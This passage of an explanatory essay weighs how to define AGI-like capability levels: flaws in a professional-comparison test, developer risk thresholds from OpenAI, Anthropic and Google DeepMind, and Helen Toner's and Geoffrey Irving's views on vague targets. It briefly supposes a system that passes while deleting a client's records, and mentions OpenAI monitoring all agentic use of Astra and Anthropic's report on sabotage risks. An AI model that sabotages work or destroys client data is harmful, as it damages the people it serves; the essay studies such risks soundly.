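The definition looks strict and fairly complete, but its name is wrong. If the judges never declared a tie, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win only about half of the comparisons and fail to reach 80 percent. The level therefore requires a system to be much better than the typical professional. A better rule would have the judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, and require the system's acceptance rate to match the professionals'.

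Chance also affects whether a system passes. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent has slightly better than even odds of completing at least 80 of 100 assignments in any one occupation, but less than one chance in 100,000 of reaching that threshold in all 20. A system with a true rate of 90 percent would reach it in all 20 about 98 percent of the time. If the test used only ten assignments per occupation and required eight successes, the 90 percent system would pass in all 20 just 23 percent of the time.

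A more dangerous gap is that the definition counts all failures the same, so a system could pass while deleting a client's records in one assignment out of fifty. The definition needs a separate limit on serious errors, and small tests can't establish that a system meets it. Even 2,000 assignments without a serious error would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that such errors happen less than about once in 670 assignments.

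A developer could satisfy the cost rule by selling the system at a loss for a week. A price rise could also make a system lose its level with no change in what it can do. This is a realistic worry, since Astra costs about 75 percent more per task than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests. Reporting the cost alongside the level, instead of making it part of the level's definition, would avoid both problems.

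The human standard will also change over time. If the professionals use AI for their assignments, the system may be compared with people who are using it. If the testers forbid AI, they will find fewer and fewer people who still work without it. They could save a set of human work from a particular year, but the assignments would become outdated and might leak into training data.

Even after these fixes, the test would cover only work that a client had already described and paid for. It would not measure whether a system can notice that a project is going wrong or keep a customer happy for a year. "Competent at commissioned computer work" would therefore be a more accurate name for the level. The test would also be expensive, since the human half alone would take about eight years of one person's work if each assignment takes a day. Astra doesn't need to be tested this way, because it completed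 only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and would almost certainly fail.

### Thresholds tied to a decision

A definition can be much simpler if it only has to support one decision. OpenAI made such a decision about Astra four weeks before the model's launch. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

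OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The threshold is also loosely worded, since OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". But uncertainty was enough to trigger the precautions, so OpenAI didn't have to settle first whether Astra met the threshold. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that it is reasonable to accept false alarms from a threshold meant to prevent harm, but not in a public verdict that AGI has arrived.

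The three leading American developers all have frameworks of this kind.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm | safeguards before release | an internal safety group advises; leadership decides |
| OpenAI | Critical: could open new routes to severe harm | safeguards during development too | the same |
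| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | a strong safety argument, recommended for the whole industry; outside review in some cases | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: significant risk, below critical | assessment and proportionate safeguards | the company's own risk process |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level: the most serious threats | an approved safety case before broad release | an internal governance body |

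OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out the difference between High and Critical, and AiNews reports that leadership keeps the final decision. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026 to start responding before a risk became critical. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes the approval the company requires before a broad release.

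Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed threshold for automated research. It applies if AI could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because an earlier version could be read to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which is much easier to achieve.

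Even this careful wording doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9 times, is too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress has doubled, so the answer could depend on which benchmarks and which earlier period the analyst uses. Anthropic (2026) had already found an earlier research threshold hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, which was sensible because it made the threshold's exact position matter less.

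The greatest weakness of these thresholds is that each company writes its own rules, judges its own models and can revise the rules later. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve a risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. Anthropic requires outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The company also says it can't commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the whole industry, so crossing the threshold would not necessarily stop it from releasing a model.

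Decision thresholds are also narrow by design. OpenAI's cyber threshold is useful to its security staff, but a school deciding what to teach can learn very little from it.

### Whether to keep a vague target

If specific thresholds work better for decisions, people could stop using general levels such as AGI altogether, as Helen Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless*. She describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. Twenty years ago every AI system was far outside the cloud, and the term usefully distinguished broad systems from spam filters. Today's systems are inside it, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others', so people who use the term often think they agree when they don't.

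Toner would replace it with milestones defined by the changes they are expected to bring. Fully automated AI research might lead to a rapid increase in AI capabilities. AI as adaptable as people might cause lasting job losses. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer depend on people. A system could reach one of these milestones long before the others, and each calls for different preparations.

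Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, counters that a vague target can still give a clear direction from afar. The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* made a similar point in January 2025 with the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets before deciding exactly where in the city to go. The directions from London to JFK and Newark airports differ by only about a third of a degree, but from the middle of Manhattan one airport is east and the other west, so "towards New York" no longer helps travellers choose a train.

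Toner accepts the argument for distant targets, and for that reason still finds "superintelligence" a useful word. The disagreement is about how far away AGI is, which depends on the ability being considered. In robotics, leading models still can't load a dishwasher, so they fall short of nearly every definition that includes physical work. In mathematics and coding, the definitions now lead to different conclusions. One person thinks the goal has been reached, while another is waiting for a system that can choose its own research problems.

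Disagreement over definitions is weak evidence that AGI is close, though the post's title treats it as a sign of that. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about twenty years ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, when no system was near meeting any of them. People also disagree because they have different interests, including commercial ones such as selling chips.

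Irving's argument still applies to decisions that would be the same under every reasonable definition of AGI. Someone deciding whether to fund research on controlling systems far more capable than Astra doesn't need to know if Astra is AGI. The argument doesn't help with a contract or law whose terms take effect when AGI arrives, because the two sides will disagree about the date and a court will need a definition it can test.
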